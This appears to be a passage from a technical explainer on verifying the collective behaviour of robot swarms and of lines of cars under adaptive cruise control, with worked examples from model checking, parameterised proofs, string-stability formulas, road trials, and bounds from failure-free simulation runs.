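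Probabilities suit planning questions, such as how many machines to send. In *Probabilistic Verification of an Ant-Based Swarming Algorithm*, Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt analysed flying vehicles that search for a target at an unknown location, partly to help with the logistics of deployment. For a safety requirement, someone first has to decide what probability of failure is acceptable.

### Detailed models and small swarms

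Without the counting abstraction, the foraging model becomes too large for PRISM at five robots. Konur and colleagues put PRISM's limit at about 10 billion states. Five activities, each with a 50-second timer, give a robot about 250 states, so four robots have about 4 billion joint states and five robots have almost a trillion. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* reports that in a later study by the same researchers, models close to the robots' actual controllers were feasible only for swarms of fewer than four.

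*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* reports a proof that 280 robots come to flash in unison, which a verification tool completed in under four minutes. Each robot has a clock that rises steadily and triggers a flash when it reaches a limit. Whenever one robot flashes, the others' clocks jump ahead by a fixed percentage. However, every clock in the proof started at an exact value, which gives the robots essentially one possible future, so the proof covers little more than a single precise simulation would. When each starting value could vary by just 1% of the clock's range, the tool still succeeded with two robots, but with three it had not finished after a minute and had already generated more than 12,000 branches.

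The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of a verification result unless the level of detail and the range of starting conditions are also given. Verifying three robots with individual positions is very different from verifying 500 robots reduced to five counters, and both are very different from verifying 280 robots with exact starting values.

### Neural-network controllers

A neural network replaces the four-line rule table with a long calculation. In a common design, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron has two cases, so a controller with 100 neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of cases, although many cannot occur. Within each combination, the output is a linear function of the sensor readings, so a program could in principle check the combinations one by one.

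In a group, every robot runs the network at every step, and its decisions change what its neighbours sense at the next step. Checking ten robots over ten steps means reasoning about 10,000 linked neuron calculations (10 robots × 10 steps × 100 neurons). Proving that ten robots never collide requires following this whole chain, so it is far harder than proving that one robot brakes whenever an obstacle is less than two metres away, which involves a single decision.

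Faster methods calculate a range for each value instead of separating the cases. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, and a later step subtracts this output from itself. The answer is always 0, but a method that tracks only ranges gives −1 to 1, because it doesn't record that the two copies are the same value. Such errors can build up across layers, robots and time steps until the calculated range includes collisions that could never happen. The same problem arose in the flashing-robot study when it tracked each clock separately. Also recording the time of each event restored the connections between the clocks, but this worked because all the clocks run at known rates, and a trained network has no such convenient link between its values.

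The shortcuts from earlier in this section also become less reliable. A grid suits the alpha algorithm because its decisions depend only on whether enough neighbours are in range. A network may react differently to two sensor readings that fall within the same grid cell, so a model that treats them as equal may miss something the real robot does. Fixing one robot as the reference is valid only if the network makes equivalent decisions when the whole scene is shifted or rotated. Engineers can ensure this by giving the network only relative positions and headings, but training alone does not guarantee it. Retraining changes the controller, so engineers then have to repeat the proof or show that it still applies.

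### The scope of a positive result

The main positive result for the alpha algorithm is quite narrow. In the model by Dixon and colleagues, two robots keep regaining contact forever if they start within range of each other, move simultaneously, have a radio range of one cell, and occupy a wrapped grid of between 5 by 5 and 8 by 8 cells. A similar result holds for a radio range of two cells on grids up to 10 by 10.

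Whether a property holds can depend on the size of the grid. Antuña and colleagues also built their own model of the algorithm and checked it under strict turn-taking. With three robots, the property held on grids of 2 by 2, 3 by 3 and 4 by 4, but failed on 5 by 5, so a check that stopped at 4 by 4 would have missed the fault. If radio reaches one cell in every direction, the two smallest grids don't test the property, because on a wrapped grid of that size every robot is always within range of every other.

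Dixon and colleagues proved that, with simultaneous movement, a failure that does not depend on the grid's wrapped edges also occurs on every larger grid. They offered no such guarantee for successes, so a small model is more useful for finding faults than for ruling them out.

The result also depends on how the algorithm is translated into a model. For two robots taking strict turns on a 5 by 5 grid, the property fails in the model of the alpha algorithm by Dixon and colleagues but holds in the newer model of the same algorithm by Antuña and colleagues. Antuña and colleagues believe their model is closer to what the algorithm's designer intended, but they say that establishing whether either model is wrong will take further work. Until then, a positive result for one model does not necessarily apply to the algorithm itself.

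Dixon, in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms* (2015), lists further gaps between the first model and real robots. A real robot's step should be shorter than its collision-sensing range, which should be shorter than its radio range, but the model sets all three to one cell. The model also leaves out unreliable reception near the edge of radio range.

All these results also hold only for the number of robots checked. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* analyses the algorithm with a method that can cover swarms of any size.

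## Proofs for any number of agents

Operators often cannot predict how many machines will still be working at the end of a mission. Parameterised verification proves a property for every number of agents. Since no algorithm can do this for every system, researchers restrict the kinds of agents they consider or leave some detail out of their models. They count agents instead of tracking each one, write proofs in which the number of agents is a variable, or describe a large group by its averages.

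### Counting instead of naming

If each of 50 identical robots is searching, waiting or carrying, a model that represents each robot separately has 3⁵⁰ joint states, about 7 × 10²³. Counting only how many robots are in each state, as the cloakroom and foraging models do, reduces this to 1,326 possibilities, such as 20 searching, 5 waiting and 25 carrying.

The number of possible counts still grows with the group. Counter abstraction stops this growth by recording only whether "none", "one" or "many" of the agents are in each state. With three states, there are at most 27 combinations, however large the group is.

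However, the model also allows behaviour that no real group has. Suppose "many" robots are waiting and one leaves. The model has to allow for either one or several remaining. It also has to allow "many" to remain after every later departure, so robots can leave for ever without emptying the waiting area. In a real group of 50, the area is empty after at most 50 departures if no robot returns. A model checker would therefore reject the claim that the waiting area eventually empties, even though it is true of every real group. A property proved for the abstract model still holds for every real group, because the model includes all of their runs.

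Kouvaros and Lomuscio use a variant that tracks the exact state of one or a few robots and records only which states the others occupy. With three states and one tracked robot, this gives 3 × 7 = 21 combinations, because the others can occupy seven non-empty sets of states. Tracking a robot allows checks of claims about individuals, such as "each robot keeps regaining contact". All robots follow the same rules, so a result for the tracked robot applies to every robot.

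### Conditions on how robots interact

The method allows a robot to act alone, with a shared environment, or with the environment and all the other robots at once. A robot can also stay idle while the rest carry on, but it cannot send a message to one particular neighbour. An earlier version in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) had no actions that a single robot shares with the environment, so it could not handle robot swarms. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) gave cutoff procedures for three classes of interaction.

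The model of the alpha algorithm uses these shared actions to represent radio range. The environment holds a counter for each grid cell. Every robot first reports its cell, and the environment then signals to each robot whether enough others are in range.

If the abstract model satisfies the property, the proof is complete. If it does not, the failure may be one of the model's false behaviours, so the tool looks for a cutoff, a group size whose result also holds for every larger group. It tests whether a real group of a given size can reproduce everything the abstract model allows the named robots to do. An action that all robots take together cannot happen until every robot is ready, so one extra robot could block the swarm. The test therefore also requires that any extra robot can always reach a state in which it is ready to join in. Some systems have no cutoff, and for those the search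 may never end.

### The alpha algorithm at every size

Kouvaros and Lomuscio applied this to the alpha algorithm on a wrapped grid of 5 by 5 cells, with a radio range of one cell and simultaneous movement. Dixon and colleagues had already found that three robots can lose contact permanently, but adding robots might have fixed the fault. Checking the abstract model was inconclusive. The tool took about nine minutes to establish a cutoff of three. It then checked groups of one, two and three robots, and the property held only for two. Because the property failed at the cutoff, the algorithm fails for every swarm of three or more.

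The paper sets α, the required number of neighbours, to 2. But in its failing run, two robots with only each other as neighbours count as connected, so α seems to include the robot itself. If so, the setting matches the α = 1 model by Dixon and colleagues, and the results for two and three robots agree.

All the robots start in one cell, and they fail in the way Dixon and colleagues found, with two robots going east while the third, which set off west, trails behind them for ever. A larger swarm can fail in the same way if all but one of its robots go east, but this becomes much less likely as the swarm grows. If every robot picks one of four headings at random, the chance that one robot sets off in the opposite direction to all the others is 19% for three robots and about 1 in 26,000 for ten. Other starts may fail too, so these are not total failure rates. The proof shows that a failing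 run exists at every size above two, but an operator would also need to know how often such runs occur.

The method can also account for faulty robots. *Verifying Fault-Tolerance in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) limits the ratio of faulty to working robots instead of the size of the swarm, and calculates the highest ratio the alpha algorithm tolerates.

### Emergence thresholds

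A cutoff has to work for every formula of a given type, which is a strong requirement. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015) look instead for an emergence threshold, a swarm size from which one chosen property always holds. Their procedure uses the abstract model to calculate a size t such that each larger swarm has the property exactly when a swarm of t robots does. Unlike the search for a cutoff, this calculation always finishes.

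The proof works because each robot in the model responds to which actions occur nearby, regardless of how many robots perform them. An additional robot can share a cell with an existing one and copy its moves without affecting the others, so a larger swarm can do everything a smaller one can. Real robots cannot share a cell, and adding a rule that made them avoid one another would invalidate this argument.

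The paper's example is the beta algorithm, Nembrini's successor to alpha. Kouvaros and Lomuscio checked whether every robot knows that it will eventually be connected to every other robot for ever. On a 5 by 5 grid, they calculated t = 16 and concluded that this property fails for all swarms of 16 or more robots.

There are two reasons for caution. The paper says that a model checker "would return false" for 16 robots, but reports no such run. Position and heading alone give 16 robots 10³² joint states, and the alpha study ran out of time at seven robots. More seriously, the example sets the algorithm's threshold, β, to 0. As the paper words the rule, a robot turns back when it has lost another robot and fewer than β of its neighbours can still detect that robot. Unless that wording is slightly off, the rule that should hold the swarm together would never apply in the example, because the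 number of neighbours cannot be below zero.

### Why position and range cause trouble

Counting works well when robots in the same state are interchangeable, but robots with limited radio range rarely are. For example, four robots that are all driving forward could be in a line, each within range of the next, or in two pairs that are out of range of each other. The counts are the same in both cases, but only the line is connected. A model that omits position therefore cannot express the requirement that the network stay connected.

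Putting the position into each robot's state restores the distinction but greatly enlarges the state space. A robot running the alpha algorithm on a 5 by 5 grid has 200 states, so the unnamed robots can occupy about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ different sets of states. A model that names every robot has fewer joint states than this for swarms of up to 26 robots. The alpha check was possible only because tools represent such sets compactly and skip the unreachable ones.

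The grid also stays the same size as the number of robots grows. A thousand robots on 25 cells would average 40 per cell, so "any number of robots" means an increasingly crowded arena. Engineers would have to treat the grid size as a second unknown to cover arenas of every size, and the undecidability results for robots on rings show how hard that can be.

With continuous positions, two robots almost never share a state, so every count is zero or one and counting saves nothing. *Parameterised Verification of Infinite State Multi-Agent Systems via Predicate Abstraction* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2017) replaces unlimited numerical variables with a finite list of true-or-false statements. In its example, a controller for trains that share a gate, a statement such as "this train is near the gate" concerns only one train. A swarm's behaviour, however, depends on the distance between each pair of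 robots, and 50 robots form 1,225 pairs.

*Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* raises a broader objection, that such abstractions omit the robots' physical motion, which may itself cause unforeseen group behaviour.

Later work applies the counting approach to learned controllers. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) studies groups of any size whose agents combine neural networks with explicit rules.

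### Swarms that act at random

Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* extends counting to robots that act with stated probabilities. Its abstract model gives an upper limit, valid for every swarm size, on the probability of an event. If this limit is too high to prove the requirement, the result is inconclusive.

In one example, robots move together along a track and should stop between 19 and 21 units from the start. Some have a position sensor whose error is −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 units, each equally likely. A robot with a sensor halts at a reading of 20 or more and signals the robots without sensors to stop. At position 18, which is short of the target, each sensor has a 0.2 chance of showing 20. The probability that at least one of n robots with sensors stops the group too early is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 20% for one robot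 and 79% for seven. More sensors make the group less reliable because any one of them can trigger the stop. The abstract model gave an upper limit of 1 for this probability, which is correct here because the probability approaches 1 as sensors are added.

A foraging example gave a more informative limit. The probability that the swarm delivers a unit of food in fewer than eight steps is at most 0.75, however many robots take part. Only one robot acts at each step in this model, so a larger swarm gets no more done in eight steps. The result is an upper bound on the swarm's performance, but an operator would usually want a lower bound. Lomuscio and Pirovano add that the abstract model can grow exponentially with the number of states per robot.

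In their earlier paper *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2018), Lomuscio and Pirovano looked for emergence thresholds when robots act at random and the property has a deadline. They tested their method on an ant-inspired algorithm for covering an area.

### Machine-checked proofs about mobile robots

A proof assistant is a program that helps a person write a proof and checks every step. The proof can leave the number of robots as a symbol, n, and treat their positions as points on a continuous plane. *Computer Aided Formal Design of Swarm Robotics Algorithms* (Balabonski, Courtieu and colleagues, 2021) uses Pactole, a library for the Coq proof assistant that describes groups of mobile robots. Each robot repeatedly looks at its surroundings, computes a destination and moves there. An imaginary opponent, called the demon, decides which robots act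 in each round and can rotate or rescale each robot's coordinates, and a theorem must hold whatever the demon does.

Proofs in Pactole establish that certain rules work and that, in some cases, no rule can. Gathering, in which all robots must meet at one point, has results of both kinds. For example, no rule can guarantee that two robots without memory will meet if they start apart and both follow it. Because the demon chooses their coordinates, each robot always has the same view, with itself at one position and the other robot at another. If the rule sends a robot to the other's position, the demon activates both and they swap places. If the rule sends it anywhere else, the demon activates only one, and they remain apart. Either way, both robots have the same view as before, so they never meet.

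A separate Coq development proves that a rule gathers any number of robots from every starting arrangement except an even split between two points. The rule assumes that each robot can see exactly how many robots are at every point, at any distance.

Exploration has similar limits. Suppose four memoryless robots stand evenly spaced on a ring of 12 positions and must visit every position and then stop. If their rule is to stay put, eight positions remain unvisited. If it is to move, the demon can make all four step in the same direction. They are then evenly spaced again, with the same view as before, so they keep moving for ever. The same argument applies whenever there are fewer robots than positions and the number of robots divides the number of positions.

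Balabonski and colleagues think these classic problems have little practical relevance, so they designed and verified a solution to a rescue problem. A search team walks away from its base through an area without working communications, and drones must form a chain of radio relays between the team and the base. They proved that, for any number of drones, the chain never breaks and no two drones are ever in the same place.

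Its assumptions are demanding. All drones fly at one altitude, move in lockstep, always reach their chosen destination and never fail. Each drone detects exactly which locations are occupied within a fixed range, which is also its radio range. The proof also covers only runs with enough relays. If the team is two kilometres away and the range is 100 metres, even a straight chain needs 19. A collision means two drones at exactly the same point, so engineers would have to add a margin for the drones' size and position errors.

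Pactole lets users describe less accurate sensors, but the proof may not apply to them. According to Balabonski and colleagues, moving a result to a slightly different setting often requires a completely new proof, even when the argument is similar.

### Any number of cars

In 2011, Sarah Loos, André Platzer and Ligia Nistor proved that cars under a particular distributed cruise controller never collide, however many there are. Their proof covers continuous motion and cars joining or leaving a lane. It uses quantified differential dynamic logic, which combines statements about differential equations with statements about all members of a group. Luckcuck and colleagues list a proof in the same logic about control algorithms for surgical robots.

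The controller's rule comes from the worst case for two cars. Suppose the following car has speed v and can accelerate at up to A. It may take as long as ε to receive new sensor data and react. In that time, it could travel vε + Aε²/2 and reach a speed of v + Aε. If its brakes guarantee a deceleration of at least b, it needs another (v + Aε)²/2b to stop. The car in front has speed w and never brakes harder than B, so it travels at least w²/2B before stopping. The follower may accelerate only if

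gap + w²/2B > vε + Aε²/2 + (v + Aε)²/2b.

Otherwise, it must brake. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, with A = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared, and a delay of half a second. The follower could need 95.3 metres to stop, while the car in front could stop in 56.3 metres. The gap must therefore exceed 39 metres. If the follower's brakes were also guaranteed to reach 8 metres per second squared, 19 metres would be enough.

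The proof extends from two cars to any number because the cars in a lane are in order. Each car only has to stay behind the one directly ahead. If every neighbouring pair keeps its order, no two cars in the lane can collide, however many there are. A car may join only if the gaps in front of it and behind it are both large enough. Drones in open air have no such order, because any drone could approach any other from any side.

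The guarantee holds only if b, B and ε are correct for every car. Worn brakes or a wet road may reduce b, and a car that hits a stationary lorry stops much faster than B allows. Position and speed readings must also be accurate, and every car must follow the controller. Even then, the theorem proves only that cars do not collide, and does not rule out a small change of speed at the front growing as it passes down the line.

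### Averages for large groups

A mean-field model replaces individual agents with an equation for the average behaviour of the group. In one example, robots choose between two sites, A and B. Once per round on average, each robot polls three robots picked at random from the whole group and adopts the majority choice. A poll can include the polling robot, or the same robot twice.

Let x be the share of robots that favour A. A poll has a majority for A if all three robots favour A, with probability x³, or exactly two do, with probability 3x²(1 − x). Together these give 3x² − 2x³. Robots that update favoured A with probability x beforehand and favour it with probability 3x² − 2x³ afterwards, so the average rate of change is

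dx/dt = 3x² − 2x³ − x = x(1 − x)(2x − 1).

The right-hand side is positive when x is between one half and 1, and negative when x is between 0 and one half. The equation therefore predicts that the initial majority always wins. Solving the equation is as easy for a million robots as for a hundred.

In a real group, chance makes some polls unrepresentative. The typical error in x is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of robots. The value of 1/√N is 1% for 10,000 robots and 20% for 25, and the constant that multiplies it depends on the model. The estimate holds only over a fixed period, because errors can grow. For example, if exactly half the robots favour A, the equation predicts a permanent tie. In practice, a small imbalance arises by chance and doubles about every 1.4 rounds, so even 10,000 robots typically pick a side within about ten rounds.

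A group can also make the opposite choice to the one predicted. The table gives the probability of this when 60% of the robots favour A at the start, calculated by applying the polling rule to one robot at a time.

| Robots | 1/√N | Chance that all end up favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 35% |
| 25 | 20% | 23% |
| 100 | 10% | About 8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ |

Once all robots agree, this rule never changes their choice. But suppose that at each update a robot has a 10% chance of ignoring the poll and choosing at random. According to the equation, a group that starts out favouring A settles at 94% support for A and stays there for ever. In a group of 25, however, enough robots will eventually make the wrong choice at about the same time to give B the majority. This takes about 230 rounds on average, or less than four minutes at one round per second. The group is then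 roughly as likely to settle on B as to return to A. Every ten additional robots roughly triple the wait, so a group of 100 would take about ten days.

*Formal Verification of Opinion Formation in Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) combines averages with model checking. The method tracks the share of robots in each state, rounded to a fixed set of values, which gives one finite model for all large swarms. In the paper's example, each robot polls 25 others and promotes a better site for longer than a worse one. The tool took about five seconds to report that the swarm always agrees on the better site. This result can hold only if the starting opinions are restricted in some way, because the model lets robots start with any opinion, and if all of them favour the worse site, no poll will return the better one.

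The method also assumes that each robot polls a random sample of a much larger group, so it leaves out position and radio range. Because it follows only the average change at each step, it cannot detect chance reversals in small groups. As in the cloakroom model, averaging hides a single misbehaving robot. In a swarm of 10,000, one robot changes x by at most 0.01%, a hundredth of the model's typical error.

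## Chains of cars with adaptive cruise control

A small change of speed at the front of a line of cars may grow until the last cars have to brake hard, even if the cars never collide. Engineers call a line string stable if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car. This collective property has an exact formula for a standard controller, and researchers have measured it on test tracks and public roads.

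Each car in the chain has adaptive cruise control (ACC), a driver aid that measures the distance and speed of the car ahead, usually by radar, and accelerates or brakes to keep a suitable gap. No central computer directs the chain, and ordinary ACC sends no messages to other cars.

### One car behind a steady leader

A common model of ACC sets the car's acceleration to

k₁(gap − η − T × own speed) + k₂(speed of car ahead − own speed).

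Here η is the gap the car keeps at a standstill, and T is the time gap. When moving, the car adds to η the distance it travels in T seconds. The constant k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects its gap, and k₂ sets how strongly it matches the speed of the car ahead.

Suppose k₁ = 0.1 per second squared, k₂ = 0.3 per second and T = 1.5 seconds. Behind a leader at constant speed, any error in this car's gap or speed oscillates, and the size of the oscillation halves about every three seconds. The error dies out for any positive values of k₁, k₂ and T, so an engineer who tests one car behind a steady leader finds nothing wrong.

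### Deriving the condition for a line

Let s, v and u be small deviations from steady driving in the gap, the car's own speed and the speed of the car ahead. The gap changes at the rate u − v, and the controller gives dv/dt = k₁(s − Tv) + k₂(u − v). Differentiating this equation and replacing ds/dt by u − v removes the gap:

d²v/dt² + (k₁T + k₂)dv/dt + k₁v = k₂ du/dt + k₁u.

Now let the car ahead speed up and slow down in a steady rhythm of ω radians per second. In complex notation, each differentiation multiplies an oscillation by iω, so the ratio of the follower's oscillation to the leader's is

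G(iω) = (k₁ + ik₂ω) / (k₁ − ω² + i(k₁T + k₂)ω).

This ratio is the transfer function, and its size |G| is the growth factor per car. The oscillation does not grow if the numerator is no larger than the denominator:

k₁² + k₂²ω² ≤ (k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω².

Cancelling k₁² and dividing by ω² leaves ω² + k₁²T² + 2k₁k₂T − 2k₁ ≥ 0. This is hardest to satisfy for very slow oscillations, where ω² is close to zero. Dropping ω² and dividing by k₁ gives the condition for string stability:

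k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2.

*Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025) gives a more general condition for controllers that use the gap and the two speeds, and it reduces to this one. If T is zero, the left side is zero, so cars that try to keep a fixed distance at every speed always fail unless they have information from beyond their own sensors.

The example gives 0.225 + 0.9 = 1.125, so the line is unstable. How fast a disturbance grows depends on its rhythm.

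| Time for one oscillation | Change per car | Size after 10 cars | Size after 20 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | −21% | 0.1 times | 0.01 times |
| 32 seconds (the worst case) | +8% | 2.1 times | 4.5 times |
| 60 seconds | +4% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |

Oscillations that repeat more often than about every 21 seconds die out along the chain. In the worst case, a swing of 6 miles per hour (mph) grows to 6.5 mph in the next car, an increase its driver would hardly notice, and to almost 13 mph after ten cars.

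Raising T to about 2.4 seconds makes the example stable, but this is slightly above the range of 0.8 to 2.2 seconds that Korbmacher and colleagues report from the international standard for ACC. It also reduces the number of cars a lane can carry. If cars are 5 metres long, stop 5 metres apart and travel at 30 metres per second, a lane carries about 1,960 cars per hour when T is 1.5 seconds and 1,320, or one third fewer, when T is 2.4 seconds.

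Doubling k₂ to 0.6 would also satisfy the condition without lengthening the time gap, but the car would react more sharply to every change ahead. According to Korbmacher and colleagues, manufacturers have favoured comfort and smooth driving, which makes their systems slow to respond. A delay in sensing the car ahead makes the condition harder to meet, because for slow oscillations it has almost the same effect as shortening T by the same amount. With a delay of half a second, the original example needs a time gap of about 2.9 seconds, and doubling k₂ while keeping the gap at 1.5 seconds is no longer enough.

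Cars that exchange data by radio can keep shorter gaps. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2014 test by Milanés and Shladover in which four cars were string unstable with ordinary ACC and string stable with a cooperative version.

### Seven production models

Manufacturers do not publish their controllers, so testers have to infer k₁, k₂ and T from how a car drives. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) reports these estimates for seven 2018 models from two makes. Each car followed a lead car that changed speed on a set schedule, and the team used satellite positioning to record more than 1,200 miles of driving.

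They added a sensing delay to the controller above, fitted it to part of one test, and checked it against the other tests. The typical error in predicted speed was between 0.1 and 0.8 metres per second. Gaps were harder to predict, especially for a hybrid car that braked much better than it accelerated.

All seven models were string unstable at both their shortest and longest gap settings. The formula shows how far they were from the limit, even without the delay. The table includes the lowest and highest results from the 14 sets of fitted values, and both settings of the car that the team later tested in a line.

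| Car and gap setting | k₁ | k₂ | T (seconds) | k₁T² + 2k₂T (needs 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, shortest | 0.070 | 0.253 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| A, shortest | 0.052 | 0.338 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| A, longest | 0.012 | 0.167 | 2.05 | 0.74 |
| D, longest | 0.022 | 0.221 | 1.85 | 0.89 |

These results came from a fitted model, so Gunter and colleagues checked one of them on the road. Seven identical cars of model A, at their shortest following setting, followed a computer-controlled leader at 50 mph. When the leader slowed quickly to 44 mph, each car braked more than the one ahead, and the 6 mph drop in speed grew to 25 mph. The last car fell below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC worked, and the system returned control to the driver.

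The average growth was about 23% per car. Model A's fitted values give at most 13% without the sensing delay and 28% with it, so the delay matters a good deal here. Even with the delay, the simulation underestimated how much the last car would slow in this braking manoeuvre, with its speed falling only to about 33 mph. A two-car test and a formula correctly predicted the fault, but the real line of cars was needed to show how severe it was.

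An earlier test of a 2015 electric car had also found string instability, though Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) noted in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* that lines of moderate length could still damp some disturbances. The line in the worked example likewise damps faster oscillations.

### Later measurements

Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021), in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, tested ten production cars of several makes at 30 to 60 km/h on a Hungarian proving ground. They compared the cars' speeds without fitting a model. On a nearly flat track, a disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last at the shortest gap setting, stayed about the same at the medium setting, and shrank by almost half at the longest.

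The last result is compatible with the finding that even the longest settings were unstable, because the time gaps differed. The longest settings of the 2018 models had time gaps of about 1.7 to 2.1 seconds, while the long setting in the Hungarian tests could exceed 4 seconds at 30 km/h. Both results fit the formula's prediction that a long enough time gap restores stability.

On a second course with slopes and bends, the typical disturbance grew along the chain at every setting. The leader kept an almost constant speed, but in one short-gap run the first follower slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10 km/h where a downhill stretch turned uphill. A slope affects each car directly as well as through the car ahead, and the formula does not include the direct effect. Ciuffo and colleagues recorded no crashes, but drivers or automatic emergency brakes had to intervene several times.

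In their flow measurements, only the shortest gaps carried about as many cars as human drivers do, roughly 2,000 per hour in a lane. After one disturbance, however, the flow fell by about 400 cars per hour as the line sped up again, to about the level of the medium setting. Instability can therefore remove much of the capacity expected from short gaps.

In a more recent road trial, one car failed even the simple test behind a steady leader. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Issues in Adaptive Cruise Control System and Traffic Implication*, drove three cars with advanced driver assistance about 3,000 kilometres in Germany in November 2023. One kept speeding up and slowing down by about 0.9 metres per second, with a period of 27 seconds, while the car ahead held its speed. The car behind it did not damp the oscillation. In the worked example, an oscillation with this period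 grows by about 7% per car.

Donà and colleagues estimated that the swings raised the car's own fuel use by only about 1%, so its owner might never notice. When they added the same swings to the lead car in a simulated line, the typical strength of acceleration and braking rose by 50% with five cars and more than doubled with 20.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, compared ACC with human drivers. In a road experiment, 25 human-driven cars absorbed small changes of speed. A simulated line of ACC cars turned similar changes into six stop-and-go waves. Zhou and colleagues say they used parameters measured by Gunter and colleagues for the simulation because no large dataset exists on ACC lines in natural traffic, so the simulation is not new evidence about the cars on sale in 2026. Human drivers do not always damp waves either.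 Korbmacher and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Sugiyama and others in which 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle.

### Using a few cars to damp waves

When the cars in a line differ, the total growth of an oscillation is the product of the cars' individual growth factors. Nine cars like the one in the example together roughly double the size of a 32-second oscillation, and a tenth car that halves it brings it back to about its original size. A few well-designed cars might therefore calm traffic that is otherwise unstable.

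Researchers first tried to damp stop-and-go waves on a ring with about 20 human-driven cars and one that could switch to automatic speed control. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes one run in which a strong wave formed after 161 seconds, raising fuel use by 64% and cutting the flow of cars by 19%. Speed variation fell by 55% once the controlled car began damping the wave, although another wave appeared while the controller was running. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a more successful run with 43% less fuel and 98% fewer episodes of heavy braking. The wave returned when a human took over again.

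An open motorway is a harder test than a ring, where every wave returns to the controlled car repeatedly and nobody can overtake. On Interstate 24 near Nashville, which carries more than 150,000 vehicles a day, a team placed 100 controlled cars among ordinary traffic. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes one of these cars, which ran its own control rule. The team expected controlled cars to make up 1 to 3% of traffic, so each would have 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles around it. The paper concludes from the recorded speeds that this car dissipated a stop-and-go wave. The team could not replay the same wave without the car, so the evidence is weaker than on the ring, where researchers could switch the controller on and off.

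Korbmacher and colleagues report that a controller trained by trial and error also improved the flow in the 100-car trial. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) estimates what smoother traffic could save across a whole motorway, using more than two months of speed data from the same road. It compares vehicle paths reconstructed from the data with smoothed versions. Heavy lorries had two to three times the potential savings of light vehicles. The study did not measure savings achieved by controlled cars.

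### Braking limits, cut-ins and mixed traffic

The formula assumes that disturbances are small and that each car always achieves the acceleration its controller commands. Under these assumptions, the 6 mph slowdown in the example grows to more than 120 mph after 40 cars. Long before that, a real car would stop or reach its braking limit, or its driver would take over. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles* (2026) uses these limits to decide how long a line can be. Its design accepts some growth in exchange for small gaps, and it simulates 30 identical vehicles to find the point at which the growth reaches a physical or safety limit.

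String stability does not rule out collisions either. The formula limits the growth of steady oscillations, but a single sharp dip in speed can still deepen from one car to the next. Korbmacher and colleagues give a stricter condition that also guarantees collision avoidance in car-following, which for this controller is k₂T ≥ 1. The follower's speed is then a weighted average of earlier speeds of the car ahead, so it never falls below that car's lowest speed. For this guarantee to hold, the cars in the example would need a time gap of at least 3.3 seconds and brakes strong enough to produce any deceleration the controller commands.

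Other drivers also disturb the line when they cut in. At 30 metres per second, the example car keeps a gap of 50 metres if η is 5 metres. If a 5-metre car travelling at the same speed moves into the middle of this gap, the gap falls at once to about 22 metres, and the controller commands braking of about 2.8 metres per second squared. This braking starts a new disturbance for the cars behind. Korbmacher and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Knoop and others in which seven cars with ACC drove almost 500 kilometres on public roads. Lane changes by other drivers made it hard to keep the group together, and lines of more than three or four cars became so unstable that they risked collisions.

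In mixed traffic, requiring every car to pass the formula is stricter than necessary, because some cars can make up for others. The standard test, which limits growth at every frequency, can also be too strict for a circular road. According to *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), it matches the exact condition there only as the number of vehicles becomes very large. A small ring has room for only certain wave patterns, so it may stay smooth with cars that would produce growing waves on a long motorway.

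## What a set of simulation runs can show

A line of identical cars is simple enough for a formula to predict its faults. Most groups of machines have no such formula and too many joint states for a model checker, so engineers simulate them and count the failures. Even if every simulated mission unfolds exactly as the real one would, what the runs establish depends on how many there are, whether they are independent, and how the engineers chose the scenarios.

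### Runs without a failure

Suppose each run draws its starting positions, weather and equipment faults at random, and ends in failure with the same unknown probability p. Then n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a clean record takes a lot of luck. The usual 95% bound is the value of p at which that luck has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3%, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to about 4.6/n.

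The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure probability is above the bound, a set of runs with no failures happens less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular swarm is safe enough, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

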